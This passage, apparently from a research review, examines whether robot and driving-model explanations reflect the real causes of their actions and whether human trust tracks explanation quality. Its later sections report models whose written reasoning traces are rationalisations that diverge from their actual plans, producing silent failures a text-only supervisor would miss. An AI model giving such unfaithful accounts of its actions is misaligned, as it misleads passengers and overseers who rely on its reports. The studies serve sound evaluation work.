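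Developers can also replace the learned network with something simple enough to check. Bastani and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with a method called VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a set of if-then rules, such as "if the car ahead is less than ten metres away and slowing, brake". The method works in rounds:

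1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds, and train a new tree on a sample that favours situations where a wrong action would be costly.
4. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

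The method runs the tree because the tree's mistakes can lead to situations the network would have avoided, and the tree has to learn how to recover from them. *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts VIPER to groups of agents, gives the weight for each situation as:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from that situation onwards, and Q(s, a) is its estimate of that total for each action a. The weight is large where the worst action would earn far less reward than the network's own choice, so the tree trains more on situations much like the critical states that Huang and colleagues wanted to show people.

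Software can then work through the rules and try to prove that the tree behaves acceptably in every state, given a model of how the world responds. Testing covers only the states that happen to come up. But the guarantee applies to the tree, not to the network it imitates, so it helps only if the tree drives the car. If the network still drives and the tree only describes it, the car may crash in a situation where the two disagree.

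This is hard to do for a VLA. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER works only with a fixed list of actions, whereas many robots need continuous movements, and that its trees can grow too deep for a person to follow. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Camera images are also a problem, because rules about single pixels would make little sense. Some recent methods for video games first use a neural network to list the objects in the image. If a car worked this way, a proof that it stops for every pedestrian on the list would not cover a pedestrian the network missed.

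### What tests in one kitchen can miss

People who want faithful explanations have a strong reply to the case for testing. Suppose a robot finds cups by their contrast with a dark table, and it works every time in the kitchen where its developers test it. Another thousand trials there would not reveal that its success depends on the table, but a faithful explanation would. *LangForce* reports a similar problem in a vision-language-action model, which succeeded almost as often without instructions as with them because the task could be inferred from the scene.

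Supporters of testing can answer that developers should vary the table, as the Toyota team did in simulation. Random variation works well for anything the testers have thought of. If each trial has a 50% chance of using a white table, ten trials will include at least one 99.9% of the time. But random variation may never reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary. Testers can use an explanation to decide what to vary next, then check the explanation by running a few trials with a different table.

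A faithful explanation can therefore help users as well as developers debugging the robot. A family with a white table would learn from it that the robot may fail in their kitchen. But the explanation has to mention the table, and a robot trained to give the reasons people give probably won't mention it.

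## Does people's trust follow the quality of the explanation?

An explanation that builds trust could also calibrate it if people trust a robot more after a good explanation than after an empty or false one. Developers who wanted trust would then have to supply good explanations. But if people respond mainly to being given a reason, any fluent sentence could build trust. Since 2016, several experiments have varied a robot's competence, what it tells people, or both.

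### Following a faulty robot

People can overtrust a robot that explains nothing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide each of 26 people to a meeting room, badly for half of them. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot". On the bad runs, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

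The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just watched it make a mistake. Applying the formula for a clean test record to those 13, we can be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar people would follow the robot.

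Smaller follow-up studies tested other faults. An experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down. Others saw the robot point to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and most of them still did not leave by the safe route they knew.

Robinette and colleagues suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Following the robot for any of these reasons doesn't show trust in it.

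In an online simulation, people's decision to follow a robot depended more on how well it had guided them before. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, had a simulated robot lead people to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a pointless figure of eight. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. When a crowd ran left while the robot led right, 45% of people followed the robot that had guided them well, and only 12% followed the one that had made mistakes. Without the crowd, 75% and 60% did.

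It is unclear which result better predicts how people would behave in a real fire. Wagner reports in a 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, that physical experiments meant to check the simulated findings have had mixed results. Smoke in a hallway is more convincing than a countdown on a screen, but people in both settings know they are in an experiment.

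### Reasons with no information in them

The idea that an empty reason can work as well as a real one comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either an empty (placebic) reason or a real one. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

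| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often agree to a favour automatically when given any reason, and that they start to think about the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them. Popular accounts tend to leave out that an uninformative reason did not increase agreement to large favours.

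The evidence for small favours is also weak, as the statistician Gelman shows in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The 33-point gain from the placebic reason comes from groups of only 15 people and has a standard error of 14 points. Across small and large favours, the gain is 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

Folkes tried to repeat the result with somewhat different wording in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), but two studies, of 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce it. In another study, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

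Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues applied the idea to robots anyway. Their 2020 paper, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, cited a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues as further evidence that placebic explanations can increase trust in intelligent systems. They tested such explanations in the evacuation simulation with 240 people, all of whom first saw the robot make its figure of eight. When the emergency began, the robot displayed one of four messages, each starting "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". For comparison, the researchers reused the group from the earlier study whose robot had made the same mistake and displayed no message.

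| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 11.9% |
| Request only | 22.0% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

More people followed as the messages became more informative, which suggests they paid some attention to the content. With about 60 people in each group, the placebic reason, "because I am a robot", persuaded only two more people than the bare request. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the placebic reason and no message. Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future work.

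Their test also found no significant difference between the placebic reason and the claim to know the closest exit. The relevant reason did work better than a bare request (p = 0.018), but the study doesn't establish that it works better than an empty one. Like the medicine-bottle study, this one had five groups, so the same stricter threshold of 0.005 would suit it. Only the difference between the exit message and no message (p = 0.00035) would be significant at that threshold. But the group without a message came from the earlier study, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to those two conditions.

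A relevant reason can also be false. The robot displayed a claim that it knew of a closer exit, but the two exits were equally far away. This claim, written by the researchers, raised the share of people who followed the robot after seeing its mistakes to 44%, almost the 45% who followed a silent robot that had made none. The claim did no harm because either exit would do, but a robot heading for a blocked exit could display the same sentence.

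Adding detail to the message didn't make it more persuasive. In a second experiment, with 120 people, a longer message describing the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building persuaded 39% of people, compared with 42% for a short one, and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. People's reports also didn't match what they did. Across the four messages in the first experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 31% followed it.

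Nayyar and colleagues predict that placebic reasons will have more influence in a real evacuation, when people are under stress. Langer and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their placebic reason failed when the favour was large. The smoke experiment can't show which is right, because everyone in its main study followed the robot without being given a reason, so an explanation could not have increased the number who followed.

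Explanations may also help trust recover after a disappointment. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot had explained. This recovery is desirable only if the refusal was sensible.

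### A robot that reports its own doubts

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations that changed with the robot's sensor readings, unlike the evacuation robot's fixed sentence. They recruited 160 people for an online simulation and analysed the 140 with complete data. Each person completed three missions with a robot scout, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then chose whether to put on protective gear. Using the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

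The robot's software modeled its task as a partially observable Markov decision problem, a model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden. The robot kept a probability for each possible threat and updated it using a chemical detector, a camera and a microphone. It then chose the recommendation with the best expected result, weighing its teammate's health against lost time. The explanations were sentence templates filled in with these quantities, so they matched what the robot had actually computed.

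One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Each version gave its verdict alone, with a confidence figure ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with a report of what each sensor had detected.

| Robot and explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
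|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty, sensor report | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Faultless, none | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Faultless, confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Faultless, sensor report | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure in the table except the share of verdicts people followed. Neither kind made a significant difference to any measure when the robot was faultless.

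Wang and colleagues made the robot worse while keeping the method of explanation the same, which the studies of explanations that won trust did not do. When the robot gave only verdicts, people rated their trust in the faulty version 2.08 points lower than in the faultless one. With sensor reports the gap was 0.50 points, and with confidence figures it was 0.03. Judging by the ratings alone, the explanations seem to cause overtrust, because people who received them trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the faultless one.

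People's decisions suggest otherwise. The robot's errors made up about 16.7% of its verdicts, so someone who obeyed the faulty robot every time would have been right about 83% of the time. People who received explanations did better than that, which means they must have rejected some of the wrong verdicts. A rough calculation shows how many. Let a be the share of all decisions in which a person followed a correct verdict, and b the share in which they followed a wrong one:

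verdicts followed = a + b

correct decisions = a + (0.167 − b)

For the group with confidence figures, a + b = 0.846 and a − b = 0.752, so a is about 0.799 and b about 0.047. This means people in that group followed 96% of the correct verdicts and 28% of the wrong ones. With sensor reports, people followed 91% of the correct verdicts and about a third of the wrong ones. With no explanation, they followed 78% and 57%. These figures assume that the robot erred equally often in every group, which may not be exactly true because failed missions started again, but the differences are large. The explanations led people to rely on the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong than they did without explanations.

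Whether the high ratings were overtrust depends on what people were trusting the robot to do. They overrated the faulty robot if they were trusting its verdicts to be correct, since it was wrong one time in six. But their ratings were about right if they were trusting it to help them complete a mission safely, because teams with explanations completed over 90% of their missions with either robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. People's decisions support this, so their reliance on the robot, at least, was largely justified. But a commander who used the trust ratings to choose a robot to send out alone could not tell from them that one had a broken camera.

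The warnings also depended on the robot's other sensors. Its confidence fell when the microphone's readings conflicted with the camera's. If the camera had been the only sensor able to detect gunmen, the robot could have been confident but wrong, and the explanation would have made matters worse.

People's sense of understanding was less well founded. A confidence figure doesn't explain how the robot reached its verdict, so people who received one with the faulty robot could not have known from it that the camera needed replacing. They still rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making at 5.51 out of 7. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, and note that they measured understanding only by asking people. Participants rated their understanding even higher, at 5.82, when the robot was faultless and explained nothing. They seem to have felt they understood it partly because it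 was always right.

The explanations worked as evidence because they would have been different if the sensors had detected something else. Displays of critical states also work as evidence, since a worse policy can produce a visibly worse display.

### False explanations of correct driving

Passengers can sometimes check an explanation against what they see on the road. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which a self-driving car was meant to drive correctly. Each person watched nine situations three times. The driving was identical each time, but the car's explanation was correct, gave the wrong reason, or got both the action and the reason wrong. The researchers dropped three situations in which the driving turned out to be imperfect, leaving 24 for analysis.

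| Explanation of braking for a pedestrian | Confidence in the driving (0 to 10) | Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 5.16 | 4.59 | 36.5% |
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.68 | 3.48 | 24.3% |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.84 | 2.71 | 16.0% |

The figures are averages over all the situations, and every difference between the three kinds of explanation was significant (p < 0.001). People were also less confident in the driving if the false explanation described a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash.

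This is the clearest evidence that trust can follow the quality of an explanation, but the study's design may exaggerate the effect. Participants saw the same drive three times with different captions, so they could easily guess that the captions mattered, whereas a passenger on a real journey hears only one explanation. Participants also rated videos and never had to decide whether to take over.

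Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that false explanations reduced people's confidence in the car even though its driving had not changed. But the reduction may have been reasonable, because a car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a similar mistake could later affect its steering. This inference is sound only if the explanation reflects what the controller detected. If a separate text generator made the mistake, the error is evidence only about the generator.

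The false explanations were also easy to detect, because anyone could see there was no cyclist. An unfaithful explanation that fits the scene is much harder to spot, and Kim and colleagues' judges accepted rationalisations about as often as explanations tied to the controller. People's trust can therefore depend on how accurately an explanation describes the road, regardless of whether it reflects how the controller made its decision.

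### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

People have even less to check against when a language model answers a question they can't solve. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people, in five groups of 25, hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument but would struggle to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

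| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures support this only for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so people who read it became somewhat better at telling the two apart. People who read arguments for and against an answer did about as well overall, and accepted wrong answers least often.

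The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and lower with every kind of explanation. This counts against the claim that explanations create false trust. However, each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points, including the apparent advantage of hearing both sides, could be chance.

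More worryingly, participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer (83% of responses), although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the actual reasoning trace helpful least often (56.5%).

Their judgements also followed these ratings much too closely. People accepted 87% of answers when they had found the trace helpful and 36% when they had not. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the answers were right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. A trace that people found helpful was therefore slight evidence of a right answer, because accuracy differed by only about 11 percentage points, but acceptance differed by 51. People rated each trace after judging its answer, so some of the gap in acceptance may exist because they marked down traces whose answers they had already rejected.

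Vision-language-action models write similar traces before they move, so people may well be just as impressed by a trace that merely reads well. The exact figures are unlikely to carry over, because half of the answers were wrong, far too many for a robot on sale, and because a passenger can often see whether the car did the right thing. Passengers also have less time to judge an explanation. Arguments for and against a plan could help someone decide whether to let a robot start clearing a table, but nobody could weigh them while a car is braking.

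Robot studies have yet to test the most dangerous combination, a wrong action with a false but convincing explanation. Kaufman and colleagues paired true and false explanations with driving that was always correct. Wang, Pynadath and Hill paired a robot's right and wrong verdicts with accurate reports of what it had computed. No robot or vehicle experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested every combination of correct and incorrect explanations and actions. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models. It found the research largely exploratory, with widely varying methods and measures, and lists appropriate trust among the open challenges.

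The nearest evidence is that people accepted 58% of wrong answers after reading a one-sided argument. In an equivalent experiment, a car could start to pull out in front of a lorry while announcing that the lane is clear, and researchers could compare how quickly people take over with and without the announcement. The same people would also need to ride in a car that drives well and makes true announcements, because someone who takes over from every car has learned nothing from the announcements.

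## Do explanations of learned policies report the cause of the action?

A persuasive explanation is less of a problem if it usually reports the real cause of the robot's action. People can't tell whether it does by reading it, but researchers can test it by changing the network, the scene or the text and checking whether the explanation and the action respond as they should. They first tested saliency maps this way, and more recently the reasoning traces that some robots generate before they move.

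### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps show the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how sensitive a network's output S is to a small change in a pixel x. If such a map highlights a pedestrian, a viewer might naturally conclude that the network responded to the pedestrian.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all, using image classifiers rather than robots. In one test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images and had to guess about new ones. A map that reports how a network works should change in both cases.

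Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when researchers randomised the network, but Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same maps for a randomised network as for a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of simple edge-detection software. They were plausible because people expect a network to rely on the edges of an object. With two further methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, so someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed how much the underlying numbers had changed.

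If a saliency map looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one, it is not evidence about the trained network. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network and still mislead people about what the network responds to.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked for misleading saliency maps in policies that play Atari games. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support. They then tested three such claims of their own, using software that let them rearrange the game.

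In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim for it, and the saliency maps did highlight the tunnel. But the highlighting grew stronger when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the right and weaker when they shifted them to the left. If the agent's aiming at tunnels explained the highlighting, the highlighting should have stayed about the same.

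Another claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. From watching the maps, the researchers thought that enemies near the player stood out more than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how much it stood out, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

The maps for Amidar also highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The score did influence the agent, which played worse when the researchers showed it random scores. But the highlighting followed much the same pattern whether or not a change to the score harmed the agent's play, so it didn't show how the score influenced the agent. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which experiments then have to test.

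### How a robot learns to write its reasons

A reasoning trace is more specific than a saliency map, since it can name an object and say why it matters. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a VLA to write the following before each movement of a robot arm:

1. the task in its own words
2. a plan for the whole task
3. the current step of the plan, with a short reason
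4. the next movement, such as "move left", with a short reason
5. the position of the gripper in the image
6. the names and positions of the objects in view

The people who recorded the training demonstrations did not write down any reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues generated them afterwards. One model described each scene, and another located the objects. A program converted the arm's recorded movement over the next four time steps into one of 729 stock phrases. A language model then received the instruction, the description and the phrases, and wrote a plan and reasons to fit them. Processing 2.5 million time steps took seven days.

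The reasons in the training data are rationalisations, because a language model made them up for movements that a person had already chosen. The robot's own traces may still influence its movements. During training, the policy learns to predict each movement with the trace as an input, and the trace includes a phrase derived from that same movement, such as "move left". The phrase makes the movement easier to predict, and the reason that comes with it helps less. A trace could therefore control the arm through the phrase while the reason has no effect.

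With a familiar camera position, the policy trained with traces succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% for the same model trained without them. With an unfamiliar camera position, the success rates were 64% and 30%.

Zawalski and colleagues also tested whether people could correct the robot by changing its trace. On the hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 32% of the time by itself. In a second set of attempts, a person could interrupt once and say something like "the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to include the correction, and the robot continued with the new trace, which stayed fixed for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%. Two VLAs that did not write traces received similar corrections through their instructions and improved less.

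Correcting the trace improved the robot's performance, so the text must have influenced its movements. But some of the corrections, such as "release the mushroom now!", were close to direct commands. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the robot follows commands in its trace than that the reasons it normally writes cause its actions.

When people use a robot's written traces to diagnose failures, it matters whether the trace caused the action or only correlates with it. In one case, a robot trying to pick up a screwdriver reached for a hammer, which its trace had labelled as a screwdriver. The wrong label may have sent the arm to the wrong tool, or the policy may have confused the tools in the image and that mistake affected the text and the movement separately. Zawalski and colleagues caution that a policy could generate one plan and act on another, but they say that traces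 and movements often correlate strongly in practice. Both explanations would produce that correlation, so it can't show which one is correct.

### Keeping the benefit without the text

A robot that performs better with traces isn't necessarily using them. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested this by training several versions of a policy on the same demonstrations. One version trained on some examples with traces and some without, so it could skip the trace during use. Another learned to write traces, then learned to move without them in a separate training stage.

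| Version of the policy | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a trace before moving | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trained with and without traces, writes none in use | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Trained on traces first, writes none in use | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Never trained on traces | 67.4% | 50.5% |

In simulation, the policy that skipped its trace did as well as the one that wrote it. Nearly all the benefit came from training on the text, which Chen and colleagues think taught the network to represent useful features of the scene. On the real robot, the arm picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often when the policy skipped the trace. The researchers suggest that the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the policy had memorised what the traces would contain.

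When they instead replaced the text with empty filler, success fell to about 64%, whereas filler had helped the language models that Barez and colleagues discuss. The content of the traces therefore mattered, at least during training. But Chen and colleagues show attempts in which the robot succeeded even though its trace contained wrong or invented details.

To find out whether a robot acts on the reasons it gives, someone has to change the trace and leave everything else alone.

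### The right trace with the wrong instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a new trace before every ten movements. The ten simulated tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate, all took place in the same scene, so the policy could not tell from the image which task to do.

The researchers used a program to replace the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They changed the names in the instruction, the trace, both or neither, and ran 600 attempts under each condition. They always counted success as completing the original task.

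| | Right trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right instruction** | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| **Wrong instruction** | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the instruction and the trace were both wrong, the policy had written the trace from the wrong instruction. To combine a wrong instruction with a right trace, the researchers ran the policy twice at each step. They gave the first run the right instruction and kept only its trace. They gave the second run the wrong instruction and that trace, and used its movements to control the robot. The right instruction could therefore affect the robot only through the trace.

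Supplying the right trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points (p = 0.001), restoring about 56% of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points. Replacing a pure rationalisation would have made no difference, so this is good evidence that a trace can help cause a robot's action.

The trace was not the only cause of the action, because success was still 38.0 points lower than with the right instruction. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. It was probably larger because the instruction also affects the movements without going through the trace. The researchers say that giving the policy two conflicting texts may also have lowered success. But a conflict can do that only if the policy uses both texts, so the trace would still not be the only cause.

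Their method of inserting the trace may also have contributed. It duplicated the markers at the start and end of the trace, and they compared its effect with normal operation at only one moment in one task. In that comparison, the first movement changed by up to a quarter of its largest component.

The wrong traces provide separate evidence of a direct route from instruction to action. With a wrong trace, the robot succeeded 76.5% of the time if the instruction was right and 11.5% if it was wrong. The insertion method cannot explain the higher success rate with right instructions, since the researchers used it only in those runs and it would be more likely to reduce success. However, replacing the names left other clues in the trace, which may account for some of the 65-point difference. For example, one altered trace still included turning a knob, although the knob was now supposedly on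 the cream cheese.

The robot may also have ignored only the traces it couldn't follow. Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five attempts to turn on the stove in which the trace was wrong. In the three that succeeded, the trace named an object that wasn't in the scene. In the two that failed, it named the cream cheese, which was there, and the robot moved toward it. Five attempts at one task are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a wrong trace may influence the robot more when it names an object that is in the scene.

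How much a trace matters also depends on the task and the policy. In earlier tests of the same policy, wrong traces reduced success by 19.3 points on these ten tasks but by 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where fewer choices depended on the text. Trinh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a policy called GraspVLA received a trace for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the trace 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) describes similar variation among language models. So a developer who has shown that one robot acts on its traces in one kitchen can't assume that another robot does, or that the same robot does in a different kitchen.

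### Driving plans that hardly use the text

A similar experiment with cars had nearly the opposite result. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 scenes. Each model received camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal, then wrote a trace and planned the next few seconds of driving. When the researchers replaced the decision in the trace with an incompatible one from a different scene, the planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100.

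They also trained versions of the model with some of the information missing:

| What the model had | Planning score at three seconds |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation text, and a trace | 92.56 |
| The same without a trace | 92.58 |
| Motion and navigation text only | 92.92 |
| Images and a trace only | 54.56 |

The model that drove without images or a trace did as well as any other. It had evidently learned to continue the car's recent motion, which is usually about right for three seconds. When the car followed its own plans in simulation, the version with only images and a trace did better than it had before, scoring 79.19, but the others all scored above 92.

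To see what happened when the cues disagreed, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned turn also changed direction, but in every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original turn. The text was a rationalisation, and a passenger could have learned this only by noticing that the car was turning the wrong way.

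Song and colleagues also measured the network's attention to each part of its input. In the last layer of a version with further training, 19% of the plan's attention went to the trace, 27% to the motion and navigation text and less than 2% to the images. Replacing the decision in the trace hardly affected the original version's plans, so attention may overstate how much the trace matters. This is another reason not to treat the attention weights in Kim and colleagues' driving network as proof that its explanations were faithful.

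The two experiments are compatible if a policy relies on its trace mainly when its other inputs don't determine what to do. DeepThinkVLA needed words to identify which of ten tasks to do, while in Song and colleagues' driving experiment, the last few seconds were nearly always enough to predict the next three. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot, which had memorised its tasks, also didn't need its text. This is only a hypothesis, since the models and their training also differed. If it is right, a car's trace may have the least influence in ordinary traffic, where passengers have the most opportunity to compare it with the driving and come to trust it.

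### What a fidelity score measures

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, studied Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from Nvidia that outputs a written explanation and a path for the car. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded clips, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5% for its reasoning. This figure is the average of two scores, neither of which measures exactly how often the explanations were false, so it does not establish that most of them were.

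The first score, which averaged 35.3%, compares the objects in the text with the objects in the scene:

object score = |mentioned ∩ present| / |mentioned ∪ relevant|

The score is the number of objects that the text mentions and that are really there, divided by the number that the text mentions or that the researchers' rules treat as relevant. Suppose a car's explanation is that it is slowing for the vehicle ahead, and the rules also treat a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement as relevant. The explanation mentions one of three relevant objects and scores 33%, even if the vehicle ahead was the only thing that made the car slow down.

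This score measures how completely and accurately the text describes the scene, not whether it reports the cause of the driving. In 94 of 282 runs, the text omitted a pedestrian whom the rules counted as relevant. The omission was faithful if the model had made the dangerous mistake of not detecting her, but unfaithful if the model had slowed down because of her. The score is the same in both cases. It is also the same if she was standing on the pavement behind the car and did not affect the driving, since the rules include pedestrians up to 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side.

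The second score, which averaged 49.6%, compares the action in the text with the planned path. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it detects cases where the text gives the action as "stop" but the car plans to keep going. The path did not match 37.9% of stated stops and 31.0% of stated decelerations, but it matched every statement about keeping in lane or moving slightly to one side. A passenger who relaxes after reading that the car will stop for a pedestrian may therefore be making a serious mistake.

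Even so, some of the mismatches may be harmless. Mayumu and colleagues counted a stop only if the car's speed fell below 0.5 metres per second by the end of the planned path. A car braking for a distant red light could fail that test and still stop in time. A match also does not show that the text caused the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses an even broader measure, defining a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result. By that definition, a robot that follows its plan exactly but drops a slippery cup has a faithfulness gap.

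The model's design makes real mismatches possible. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a model in the same family, in which a separate component generates the path using the internal states that the language component stored while processing the scene and writing its text. The path therefore depends on more than the words. Mechanistic faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues define it, would require the image to affect the path only through the words.

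### Random variation and a disturbed image

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered 10% of their area, then checked whether the text and the path changed.

| Result of the disturbance | Share of 265 runs |
|---|---|
| Text and path both changed | 83.4% |
| Only the path changed | 14.3% |
| Only the text changed | 1.9% |
| Neither changed | 0.4% |

They classify the runs in the first row as faithful and those in the second as silent failures, because the driving changed with no sign of it in the explanation. A supervisor who monitored only the text would have missed those changes. But the test has a serious weakness because the text often changed even when nobody had disturbed the image. In 88 of the 100 clips, the three original runs did not all produce the same explanation.

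We can use that figure to estimate how often two undisturbed runs would differ. If two of the three explanations matched in each of the 88 clips, then two of the three possible pairs differed, and the overall rate is 0.88 × 2/3, or 59%. If all three differed in each of those clips, the rate is 88%. With the disturbance, the text changed in 85.3% of runs, so the disturbance may have increased the rate of change by as much as 27 points, or not at all.

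The paths also varied at random. When the model generated two paths for the same disturbed image, their average spread was about a metre. In some of the silent failures, the model may therefore have drawn a different path for the same manoeuvre by chance. Researchers would need many runs with and without the disturbance to separate its effect from chance.

Even then, a change in both outputs would not be enough to show that the text explains the path. If the text changed from "slow for the pedestrian" to "keep in lane" while the path changed from a gentle stop to a sudden swerve, the run would count as faithful, although the new text does not explain the new path. Removing the pedestrian, as in the fallen-tree test, would be more informative than blurring the image.

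Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical condition for perfect faithfulness:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

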